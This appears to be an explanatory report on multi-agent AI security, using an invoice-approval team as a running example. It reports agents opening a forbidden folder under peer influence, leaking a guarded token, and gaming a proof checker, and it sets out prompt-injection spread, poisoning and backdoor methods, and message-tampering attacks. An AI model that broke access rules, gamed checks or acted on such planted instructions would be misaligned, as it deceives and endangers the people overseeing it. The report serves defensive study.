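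*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that suits this problem better than a correlation does. The measure is the number of different attacks needed to compromise every model in a group. It ranges from one, when a single attack works on all of them, to the number of models, when each needs its own attack.

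Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation, so products with different names may have picked up the same weaknesses from one teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a group of eight models from five developers on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and the average number of attacks needed fell from 5.4 to 4.1. After further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6, it fell to 3.8. In a less varied group of six models, five of them Qwen, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after the first round of training and to 1.7 after the second.

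Testing each model separately would mostly miss this change. In a group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5%. The attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests, and the attacker had access to the models' internals, so the exact counts may not apply to hidden text in a delivery note. The counts are also upper estimates, because a better search might have found a smaller set of attacks that compromised the same share of the group.

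### How compromise spreads

Even agents that share no weakness are not independent if one can compromise another. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and a single doctored image spread from agent to agent until it had compromised almost all of them. Lee and Tiwari did something similar with text in *Prompt Infection* (2024). According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), they showed that one compromised agent could infect others through ordinary messages, and that the infection spread much like a disease.

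In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in a more realistic setting, a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the laboratory manager or the robot's operator. In one run, the agent that received the message passed it to a colleague, who passed it to the manager, who told the robot's operator to prepare the mixture. The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter for exact copies would have missed it.

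Without a defence, 23% of runs ended in an explosion. Peigné and colleagues tested two defences, adding safety instructions to every agent and using "vaccines", which are false memories of having safely handled a malicious request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others. They measured cooperation separately, as the share of odd but harmless requests that agents carried out.

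| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Averaged over five older OpenAI models, with 36 runs for each model and defence, the active vaccine prevented the most explosions without measurably reducing cooperation, so it looks like the best choice. But results varied a great deal between models. On GPT-3.5, both kinds of safety instructions led to more explosions than no defence.

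An and colleagues ran a broader test of how compromise spreads, with 1,356 cases on six existing agent systems. When GPT-4o-mini agents were writing code, one malicious agent got the whole team to follow its instruction every time in two systems, MetaGPT and LLM Debate. The rate was only 20% in a third, CAMEL. But CAMEL solved just 14% of its coding tasks without an attack, so its agents may have failed to carry out the attack for the same reason they failed at the tasks.

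Defending against one attack goal sometimes made another easier to achieve. Repeating the original task after the untrusted text reduced the success rate of hijacking MetaGPT from 79% to 10%, but raised that of extracting secrets from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues' own defence deletes from an agent's working state everything the task doesn't need. In another system, AutoGen, it reduced hijacking from 93% to 8% and nearly eliminated the theft of secrets, but attempts to spoil the team's work still succeeded 83% of the time.

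An and colleagues measured the team's final output, which one compromised agent can sometimes corrupt without compromising any other agent, so their percentages don't show how often compromise spreads between agents.

Where compromise spreads, the number of compromised agents may be within the limit f at the start of a run but exceed it before the agents vote. This can raise the risk more than a common cause does. If each of the five agents has a 2% risk, and each one compromised at the start has a 10% chance of converting each teammate, the chance of a compromised majority rises to about 0.67%, some 86 times the independent figure, even if converted agents convert nobody else. If a single compromised agent always converts the whole team, the chance is 9.6%, the same as the chance that at least one of the five is compromised at the start.

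Compromise that spreads between agents also undermines the assumption that they do not collude, because an agent that accepts a compromised teammate's instructions is then working for the same attacker.

Restricting what agents can send each other is more promising than asking them to be careful. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, and four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The invoice workers already have some protection because they report only to the coordinator. If their reports can contain only "pass" or "fail", a compromised matcher can still lie about an invoice but can hardly send the coordinator instructions.

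### Influence without instructions

An agent can also change another's behaviour just by reporting what it has done. The security company Check Point tested this with an agent in a finance team. The agent needed a file from a folder it had orders not to open, and it could read updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance. Laurmaa, an engineer at the company, reports in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that the agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind. The rate rose to 74% when four teammates first promised to obey the rule and later said they had opened the folder, and to 98% when eight did so.

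Urging from teammates to break the rule had the opposite effect, reducing the agent's violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's reversal, the agent never cited its teammates as a reason, so investigators who read only its log would not learn what had influenced it.

Check Point tested one model and adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes any influence easy to see. An attacker would also rarely control eight teammates out of ten. In an earlier version of the test, a single reversal raised violations from 33% to 48%. That is still a substantial effect for a message that contains no instruction, and a filter that looks for malicious commands would miss such a message.

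Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from a shared store of work. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic proof checker. The system added accepted proofs to a common library, where other agents found the trick and began to use it. Some agents noticed, filed complaints and proposed fixes, and these warnings travelled through the same connections as the trick. No attacker was involved, but one who could place a single file in such a library would reach every agent that read it.

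### What mixing models removes

Reid and colleagues call the failure of redundancy among agents on the same model "monoculture collapse", and note that sharing a model is normal practice because standardisation is cheaper. The obvious remedy is to use different models from different suppliers, in line with Castro and Liskov's advice to run different code on each machine. This removes only some of the shared causes of failure.

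| What the agents share | How one event compromises several of them | What a mix of models changes |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Someone tampers with the model file | Confines the damage to agents on that model |
| Training data or a teacher model | Different suppliers' models acquire the same weakness | Little, and buyers often can't tell |
| An instruction template | Every agent has the same loophole in its standing instructions | Helps if some models don't fall for it |
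| A document source | Several agents read the same hidden text | Helps if the text fails on some models |
| A tool | Someone alters the tool's results, which every agent believes | Nothing, if the false results look normal |

In the invoice team, which roles share a model matters more than how many models there are. A forged invoice gets paid only if both the matcher and the account checker pass it. If the outside firm's account checker uses a different model from the other four workers, tampering with their model compromises the matcher but not the account checker. If it uses the same model, a flaw in that model could be enough to get the invoice paid. The company can ask the firm which model it uses for free, whereas replacing the reader's model would cost money and bring almost no benefit.

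Models from different suppliers may still share weaknesses. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the existing judge. The combination whose errors least resembled the judge's improved on the judge the most, by 10 points, and it used two sizes of the same model family. Six combinations are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest choosing models by how much their errors differ rather than by supplier.

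Using a variety of models can also bring in a weak member. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports a test in which the company AE Studio gave coding agents a secret token to guard and access to a forum where other agents offered help in exchange for the token. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaking. Each extra supplier is another possible source of a tampered model. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that attackers have already tried to plant models with backdoors on Hugging Face.

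A weak member matters more when compromise spreads easily between agents. If a payment needs every checker's approval and the checkers can't influence each other, one weak checker leaves the others' protection intact. If any compromised agent can convert the rest, attackers can take over the team through its weakest member. In that case, replacing one of the five agents that each have a 2% chance of being compromised with one that has a 6% chance would raise the team's risk from 9.6% to 13.3%. A company should therefore restrict what its agents can tell each other before mixing models.

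Mixing also leaves more risk than a company might expect from the number of suppliers. If it removed half of the common cause in the five-agent example, the chance of a compromised majority would fall from 0.21% to 0.11%. That reduction is worth having, but the chance would still be about 14 times what it would be if the agents were compromised independently. A company can get some idea of the remaining risk by collecting attacks that work on one of its agents and running them on the others, as Dziemian and colleagues did on a larger scale.

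## Whether poisoned training data stays within a few agents

An attacker can use data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, to give the model a backdoor without breaking into anything. If the poisoned data reaches only one member of a team, this is another way to compromise one agent. But the attacker may compromise several members at once if they share a model trained on that data.

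### How threat models limit poisoning

Threat models usually limit poisoning in one or more of these ways:

- By share: the attacker controls at most a certain percentage of the training data.
- By number: the attacker controls at most a certain number of examples, or of participants in the training.
- By stage: the attacker can reach one stage of training but not another. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of general text (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning).
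- By exclusion: poisoning is out of scope.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, combine several of these. They measure the lowest percentage of poisoned data at which a model rapidly starts to learn a backdoor. They assume the data comes from many users, so an attacker's costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of data poisoned. They trust the training environment and exclude supply-chain attacks.

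Their cost argument is about the amount of poisoned data, but they measure it as a percentage of the dataset. The two are equivalent only if the dataset size is fixed, which becomes a problem with language models.

*A Survey on Agentic Security*, which covers 274 papers, reports that defenders have paid less attention to poisoning than to prompt injection (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025).

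### One attacker or several in joint training

Older work on federated learning assumes a limit on the number of malicious participants. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into one model. A malicious participant can poison its data or send a false update directly.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, assumed exactly one malicious participant to find out what a very constrained attacker could do. In one experiment, ten participants trained a model to recognise clothing, and the attacker wanted it to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. Averaging with nine honest updates would have diluted the attacker's update, so the attacker multiplied it by ten. Within a few rounds, the model confidently mislabelled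 the sandal but still worked well on everything else.

Poisoning the attacker's data did not change the shared model's answer, even with 1,000 copies of the mislabelled sandal, because averaging diluted what the attacker's copy of the model had learned. The effect stayed within one participant here only because the attacker followed the rules when sending its update.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, instead assumed that up to f of the n participants may be malicious, know everything about the system, and collude, but that the server can be trusted. They showed that one attacker can defeat averaging completely, because an attacker who knows the other updates can choose one that moves the average anywhere.

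Picking the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others protects against one attacker but not two. One attacker can send an extreme value that pulls the average away from the honest updates, and the other can get its own update picked by placing it at the new average.

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores distant updates:

1. For each update, find the n−f−2 other updates closest to it.
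2. Add up the squared distances to those updates. The total is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

The guarantee requires more than 2f+2 participants, where f is the number of malicious ones. With seven participants, two of them malicious, each score uses the three closest updates. Real updates are long lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show how the rule works. In this example, the five honest participants send 7, 8, 9, 12 and 14, which average 10.

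| Update | Sender | Total squared distance to all six others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Honest | 9,052 | 30 |
| 8 | Honest | 8,807 | 18 |
| 9 | Honest | 8,576 | 14 |
| 12 | Honest | 7,967 | 29 |
| 14 | Honest | 7,631 | 65 |
| 25 | Attacker | 6,784 | 546 |
| 100 | Attacker | 46,159 | 20,765 |

The simpler rule picks 25, an attacker's value. Krum picks 9, whose three closest updates are 8, 7 and 12, giving a score of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

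Krum limits what colluders can do, but collusion still helps them. Suppose both attackers send 13. Each 13 is at distance 0 from the other and distance 1 from the honest updates 12 and 14, so it scores 2 and Krum picks it. If only one attacker sends 13 and the other sends 100, the 13 scores 18 and loses to 9 and 12, which both score 14. Two attackers can therefore get a value chosen when one attacker can't, but the value has to be close to the honest updates.

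In an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, a lone attacker trained its update to mislabel the sandal while doing well on ordinary data and resembling the other participants' updates. Krum chose that update in 26 of 40 rounds, even though only one of the ten participants was an attacker and Krum's condition allows for three. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which is about whether training keeps moving in roughly the right direction, because a model can improve steadily and still mislabel one image. The proof's conditions also don't generally hold for neural networks.

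Researchers are still working out what this family of rules guarantees. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that usually performs better in practice, is robust. They measure robustness by how accurately a rule estimates an average when some participants are malicious, so the proof doesn't rule out a backdoor either.

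"Non-collusive" can also mean something much weaker in this literature than it does here. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) call an attack non-collusive if the compromised participants share no information while they build their updates. But in their main scenario, one attacker has infected all the compromised devices with the same malware and they all pursue the same goal, which amounts to a joint plan agreed in advance. They define the term this way because compromising 20% of a million participants means 200,000 devices, and keeping that many in contact takes substantial resources and is easy to detect. This is a good argument that attackers will avoid communicating, but not that they will lack a common plan.

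### Why a percentage is a poor limit

Stating the limit as a percentage suggests that bigger datasets are safer, because an attacker would have to plant more examples to reach it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

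The experiments used 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received proportionally more data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

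A threat model might assume that an attacker controls at most 0.001% of the training data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, this limit allows about 70 of them, too few for the attack to work. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, it allows about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs. Anyone who tested the limit only on the small model would wrongly conclude that it also prevents the attack on the large one.

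In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number 250 deserves less weight because producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and the models were small by current standards. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Anthropic's account of the work leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A threat model should limit the number of poisoned examples, but nobody can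 yet say what limit would be safe against a backdoor that approves forged invoices.

### Getting text into the training data

Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting documents into a developer's dataset, not writing enough of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on public web pages.

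They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On those pages, planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. Of the pages where they survived, 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of all pages.

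At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages would have no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who first picked out the pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts.

But 250 comments are a much smaller dose than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, since the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents ran to well over a thousand tokens each. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for every spam filter.

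Poisoned training data had a modest effect on finished models in a study by Graf and colleagues, who planted claims that one brand was better than another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples then reduced the difference from an unpoisoned model from 19 points to under 3, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

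Training data has been poisoned in at least one real case. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

### Three ways to poison an agent

Later training can weaken a backdoor planted during pretraining. An attacker can instead poison the examples that teach a model to act as an agent, which come much later in training. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent.

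An attacker can supply some of the fine-tuning examples, or release a model that already has a backdoor and wait for a developer to build on it. A third method, environment poisoning, exploits the way many developers now collect examples. They record a strong "teacher" agent carrying out tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on the records. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys it, and the student learns from the records to do the same.

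The table shows how often the finished agent leaked a user's information to the attacker when the trigger was present. τ-Bench tests customer-service agents that use tools, and WebArena tests agents that browse websites.

| Entry point | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 97% (100 poisoned examples, 2.5% of the data) | 99% (454 examples, 1%) |
| Base model with a backdoor, then clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |
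| Environment | 100% (200 examples, 5%) | 92% (1,242 examples, 2.3%) |

The attack's success rate rose sharply once there were enough poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect and 80 worked about 1% of the time, but 100 worked 97% of the time. The number needed varied with the task, and on WebArena the smallest number with any effect was 225.

In the environment attack, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the student might have been falling for an ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by trying the same text on the student before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 92% after fine-tuning on the poisoned data. The attacker never edited the dataset, so allowing only trusted staff to edit it wouldn't have prevented the attack.

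A developer would have had little reason to suspect the data. Fine-tuning on it raised the share of τ-Bench tasks completed from 23% to 44%, because most of the records were good. Even the best filter caught only 69% of the poisoned web examples and missed more than 300. On τ-Bench, the best filter caught 21% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

These experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The base-model tests started with heavy poisoning (50% of the examples for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena), which may have made those backdoors unusually hard to remove. All the tests used single agents.

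### One backdoor in several workers

In the invoice team, four workers run on one model. Suppose an attacker has poisoned that model's training data so that the model approves anything from a supplier whose name contains a certain odd spelling. Suppose also that the outside firm's account checker uses a product with a different name, which the firm fine-tuned from the same base model. The thief submits a forged invoice with the odd spelling. The coordinator passes the supplier's name to the matcher, the approver and the account checker, and all three approve.

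Like the instruction that the thief planted in two places, the backdoor makes the workers collude without exchanging a message. The thief made the plan before the company set up the team, and the training data carried it to each worker. A threat model can therefore contradict itself if it allows an attacker to poison a shared base model but assumes that compromised agents never act on a joint plan. The tampered model file that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt described raises the same problem, except that the workers in this example don't need hidden signals.

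A backdoor might also make agents carry out a joint plan more reliably than instructions do. In *TAMAS*, plans that needed two agents often failed because one of them didn't do its part. If each of two agents responds to the trigger 97% of the time, as in the first τ-Bench result, both respond at least 94% of the time, even if their failures are independent. This is only an extrapolation from single agents, but a straightforward test would be to fine-tune one poisoned model for two roles and count how often both respond.

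The company should also ask the outside firm which base model its account checker was built from, though the firm may not always know. Two products fine-tuned from the same base can share its backdoor, so knowing that the checker uses a different model is not enough. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the backdoor survived training on thousands of clean examples.

Testing the workers beforehand may not reveal the problem. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two triggers are present, one of which a developer's tests are unlikely to include, such as a particular customer's name. For the invoice team, that trigger could be the company's own name on the invoice.

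A limit on the amount of poisoned data therefore doesn't limit the number of compromised agents. A few hundred examples might compromise one worker or every worker, depending on where they enter. The shared model is a common cause of the kind already discussed, but here it also gives the compromised agents the same plan.

### When poisoning is compatible with non-collusion

An analysis can consistently allow for poisoned training data and rule out collusion if the data affects only one agent, or if the agents it affects have no common plan.

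Poisoning is most clearly contained when a team's members start from a clean base model and are fine-tuned separately on separate data. An attacker who poisons the matcher's examples then compromises only the matcher. But the datasets must come from separate sources. If two developers send their teacher agents to the same website, one hidden instruction there can end up in both datasets. And if a single attacker deliberately poisons both datasets for the same theft, the agents are again following one plan, even though they were trained separately.

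The assumptions are also compatible if only one agent in the team uses the poisoned model. In the invoice team, the matcher and the account checker most need different base models, since a forged invoice has to get past both.

Giving each worker only the information it needs helps less. If the account checker sees only a bank account number and the matcher never sees one, no single trigger can reach both. But an attacker could still train in two triggers, one for each role, and put both on the same invoice, though this would take more poisoned examples and more knowledge of the team.

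Some backdoors don't violate the property that the analysis protects. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested would make every worker running on the model produce gibberish at the same moment. The coordinator would then receive no valid passes, so it would release no money. That would be a serious failure for a company that needs to pay its suppliers on time, but it wouldn't break a guarantee that the company pays only genuine invoices.

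Finally, an analysis can put poisoning out of scope, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did for the supply chain. This is consistent, but the results then apply only to companies with another reason to trust their base model. A company without such a reason should treat all the agents built on that model as a single agent when it counts how many an attacker might control. The invoice team then counts as two agents if the outside firm's account checker has a different base model, and as one otherwise.

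## What secure messaging between agents does and does not protect

The invoice team's threat model excludes altered messages. The company can justify this only if messages between the agents are secure, including the account checker's answers, which arrive over the internet from an outside firm. "Secure" can mean at least six different things, and a system may provide only some of them.

### Six properties of a secure message

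| Property | Meaning | What a thief can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender identity | The message comes from the agent it names | Send the coordinator a "pass" in the account checker's name |
| Unaltered content | The message arrives as the sender wrote it | Change the account checker's "fail" to "pass" |
| Delivery | The message arrives, and in time | Block the "fail" and hope the coordinator treats silence as approval |
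| Freshness | The message is not a copy of an old one | Resend last month's "pass" to get the same invoice paid twice |
| Secrecy | Only the intended recipient can read it | Learn the number of an open purchase order and write an invoice to match |
| Same message to every recipient | The sender can't tell different agents different things | Use a compromised reader to show one agent a genuine account and another the thief's |

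The first two properties together make up message integrity. Agents can get it from digital signatures or from a message authentication code, which the sender and receiver compute from the message and a shared secret key. The code is faster to compute, but either the sender or the receiver could have produced it. Of the two methods, only a signature would settle the argument if the outside firm later denied having passed an invoice.

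Neither tool provides freshness by itself, because last month's signed "pass" still has a valid signature. The coordinator can fix this by sending a new random number with each question and requiring the signed answer to include both that number and the invoice number. No code can guarantee delivery, because an attacker can cut the connection. The invoice team releases money only after explicit passes, so a thief who blocks messages can delay payments but can't steal them.

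If agents encrypt messages so that only the receiving agent can read them, a monitor can't check those messages for signs of collusion. The invoice workers avoid this problem because they report only to the coordinator, which reads everything they send.

The last property matters if the reader sends its results directly to several agents. A compromised reader could give the account checker a genuine supplier's account and give the coordinator the thief's. The checker would honestly approve the account it saw, and the coordinator would release money to the thief's account. In the invoice team, the coordinator passes on the reader's results, so everyone works from the same copy.

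Many agent teams lack even message integrity. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication. Agents often recognise one another by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, both of which an attacker can imitate. The attacker may only need to insert the words "account checker: pass" where another agent will read them as a real result.

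### An attacker between the agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who compromises no agent. The attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, intercepts and rewrites the messages between one victim agent and its teammates. The study models a team only as agents that exchange messages, without tools or outside databases, so it isolates what an attacker can do by controlling the channel.

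An attacker may also alter messages to make the team refuse its task, a form of denial of service. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a later study of how agents should decide whom to believe, used this attack and measured its success as the share of requests the team refused.

Message integrity stops the rewriting, because an altered message fails the check. It does much less against denial of service, since the same attacker can still stop the work by blocking the messages. The company would at least see that someone had interfered, and wouldn't mistake the failure for an overcautious model. Message integrity completely prevents the invoice thief's attack, which needs a false "pass" to arrive.

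*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) trains a language model to do the tampering. The method searches through possible sequences of alterations over several rounds of conversation and trains the model to prefer the steps that worked better. The paper argues that safety training has made agents harder to attack directly, which leaves their communication as the most promising target. The alterations are meant to be hard to notice, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording is a poor defence. A signature check will catch even a single changed digit, however natural the altered message looks.

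### Agreement with signed messages

When messages are unsigned, three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor, because the traitor can misreport what another general told him. Lamport and colleagues also considered signed messages, assuming that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

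With at most f traitors, the method works like this:

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a correctly signed order that is new to him keeps it, adds his own signature, and forwards it to every lieutenant who hasn't signed it.
3. The forwarding stops after f+1 rounds, counting the commander's own message as the first.
4. Each lieutenant applies the same rule to the orders he has kept. For example, he obeys if there is exactly one and retreats otherwise.

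Take the case that was impossible before, with a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor. Suppose first that Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 2 can't fake an order to retreat because he can't forge the commander's signature. Lieutenant 1 therefore has only one valid order, and attacks.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, and they forward these orders to each other. Both hold the same two orders, so both retreat. They can also prove that the commander is a traitor, because his signature is on two conflicting orders.

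The extra rounds deal with larger numbers of traitors. Only a disloyal commander can create two valid orders, and since he is one of the f traitors, at most f−1 lieutenants are traitors too. An order that first reaches a loyal lieutenant in the last round carries the signatures of f other lieutenants. At least one of them is loyal and has already forwarded the order to everyone who needed it. A traitor therefore can't hold back an order and show it to only one loyal lieutenant in the last round.

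Collusion doesn't weaken this result. Lamport and colleagues explicitly allow traitors to forge one another's signatures, so the traitors can share all their keys and follow any joint plan.

The result depends on delivery, since a general must be able to tell that a message is missing. Castro and Liskov's replicas can't tell this, so they need 3f+1 members even though they authenticate their messages. The result also guarantees only that the loyal generals agree with one another. If five of seven generals are traitors, the two loyal ones will hold identical lists of everyone's opinions, but the traitors can decide the outcome of a majority vote on those lists.

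### A signed message can be false

Signatures prevent a compromised agent from misreporting other agents' messages, but it can still misreport what it has seen or concluded. If hidden text in a delivery note takes over the matcher, the matcher signs a false "pass" with its own key. The message comes from the matcher, arrives unaltered and on time, answers the current question, and stays secret, but the company still pays for goods that never came.

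Sometimes the company can reduce this problem by having the data signed closer to its source. Suppose the supplier register signs each record it returns, and the account checker has to attach that record to its answer. The coordinator can then use ordinary software to compare the account on the invoice with the account in the record. A compromised checker can no longer invent a match, although it could still withhold a record or attach an outdated signed one.

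This works because the register holds a definite answer. The matcher, by contrast, has to judge whether a delivery note that says "assorted fittings, two pallets" corresponds to an order for 400 brackets, and has no trusted record of that judgement to attach. Even if the company signs both documents, somebody still has to compare them.

### Signing a state that nobody can read

Agents can communicate without text. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers for every token and stores them in a key-value cache. One agent can send this cache to another that runs on the same model, and the second can continue as if it had done the reading itself. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) examines what happens when one of the senders is malicious.

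In one system, each of several specialists holds part of the evidence and sends the coordinator a short visible message along with its internal state. The main test used the 65 HiddenBench tasks and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and answers had to match the answer key exactly. Teams that exchanged internal states got 33.8% right, compared with 23.1% for teams that exchanged only text. With so few tasks, that gap could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark, HotPotQA, the scores were 45.0% and 24.4%. The internal states are large, at about 279 megabytes per HiddenBench task.

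The same channel gives a malicious specialist a lot of power. The table shows the team's accuracy with one malicious specialist per task. Without an attack, the team scored 32.3%. The filter rejects a specialist whose state contains unusually large numbers compared with the other specialists' states.

| What the malicious specialist does | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a chosen wrong answer | 23.1% | Not tested |
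| Replaces part of its state with random numbers | 0% | 33.8% |
| Multiplies part of its state by eight | 0% | 38.5% |
| Optimises its state to mislead the coordinator, keeping the numbers a normal size | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Brito and Baquero also tried a verifier that reads the specialists' visible messages. It raised accuracy to only 15.4% against random numbers and 13.8% against multiplied ones, because a specialist can send a corrupted state along with a sensible message. When the specialist argued for a wrong answer, the verifier slightly lowered accuracy, and it rejected 89 honest specialists along with 33 malicious ones.

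The optimised attack got past the filter every time, but it needs full access to the coordinator's model and a separate calculation for each task. States optimised on one task and reused on another did much less damage. The filter also assumes that at most one specialist is malicious. If two are malicious, it either leaves one in place or, if allowed to reject two, discards about half the evidence.

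For the integrity check, the sender computes a message authentication code for each state, covering the specialist's identity, the session, the model, the visible message and a fingerprint of the state itself. If anyone swaps or edits the state on its way to the coordinator, the code no longer matches. The check accepted all 774 honest states and rejected all 295 tampered ones.

A sound code should get a perfect score, so this result mainly shows that the software works. Brito and Baquero's older runs hadn't saved the full states, so the 295 rejections are based on recorded identities and descriptions. They tested changes to the actual numbers separately, on a smaller scale.

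Every attack in the table starts inside the specialist and would pass the check, because a malicious specialist holds its own key and can compute a valid code after corrupting its state. The code can show only that nothing changed after it was computed. Brito and Baquero put malicious specialists out of scope, along with stolen keys and compromised coordinators.

When the coordinator discarded the corrupted state and used the others, accuracy returned to 33.8%, even after the optimised attack. But in those runs the researchers had marked the corrupted specialist as having failed the check. The recovery results therefore show how well a team can do once it knows which state to discard, and the check can identify that state only when the tampering happened in transit.

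### What A2A authenticates

Companies are starting to connect agents through shared standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now oversees. A2A lets one organisation's agent give work to another's. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes the steps. An agent publishes a "card" listing its skills, address and required credentials. The client agent fetches the card, may check its signature, picks a connection method it supports, and sends a message.

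The word "may" means that signing the card is optional. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain even if everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to convert version 1.0.0 of the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the map for attacks. Their experts reviewed 16 candidates, confirmed 11, rejected four and discarded one as a duplicate. The confirmed weaknesses are gaps in the written standard, which a particular company's software may close by other means.

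A2A lets each agent verify who contacted it directly, but its messages don't identify who started the job or which agents have handled it since. Suppose the outside firm's account checker passes a lookup to a subcontractor's agent, which asks for a login to the company's bank. The company receives this request through the account checker, so the request appears to come from the account checker. If the account checker is compromised, it can keep the login and reuse it later.

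A2A gives each conversation an identifier so that an agent can remember earlier messages, but the standard doesn't say who owns it. Another customer of the outside firm who learned the invoice team's identifier could join the conversation with its own genuine credentials. It could write that a certain account belongs to a known supplier, and the account checker might treat that claim as part of the history. It could also ask questions whose answers reveal the company's business.

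The protocol also does not verify what agents claim about themselves. A signed card proves who published it, but not that the agent has the skills it lists. A thief could set up an agent under its own name, advertise excellent account checking, and collect the bank details clients send it.
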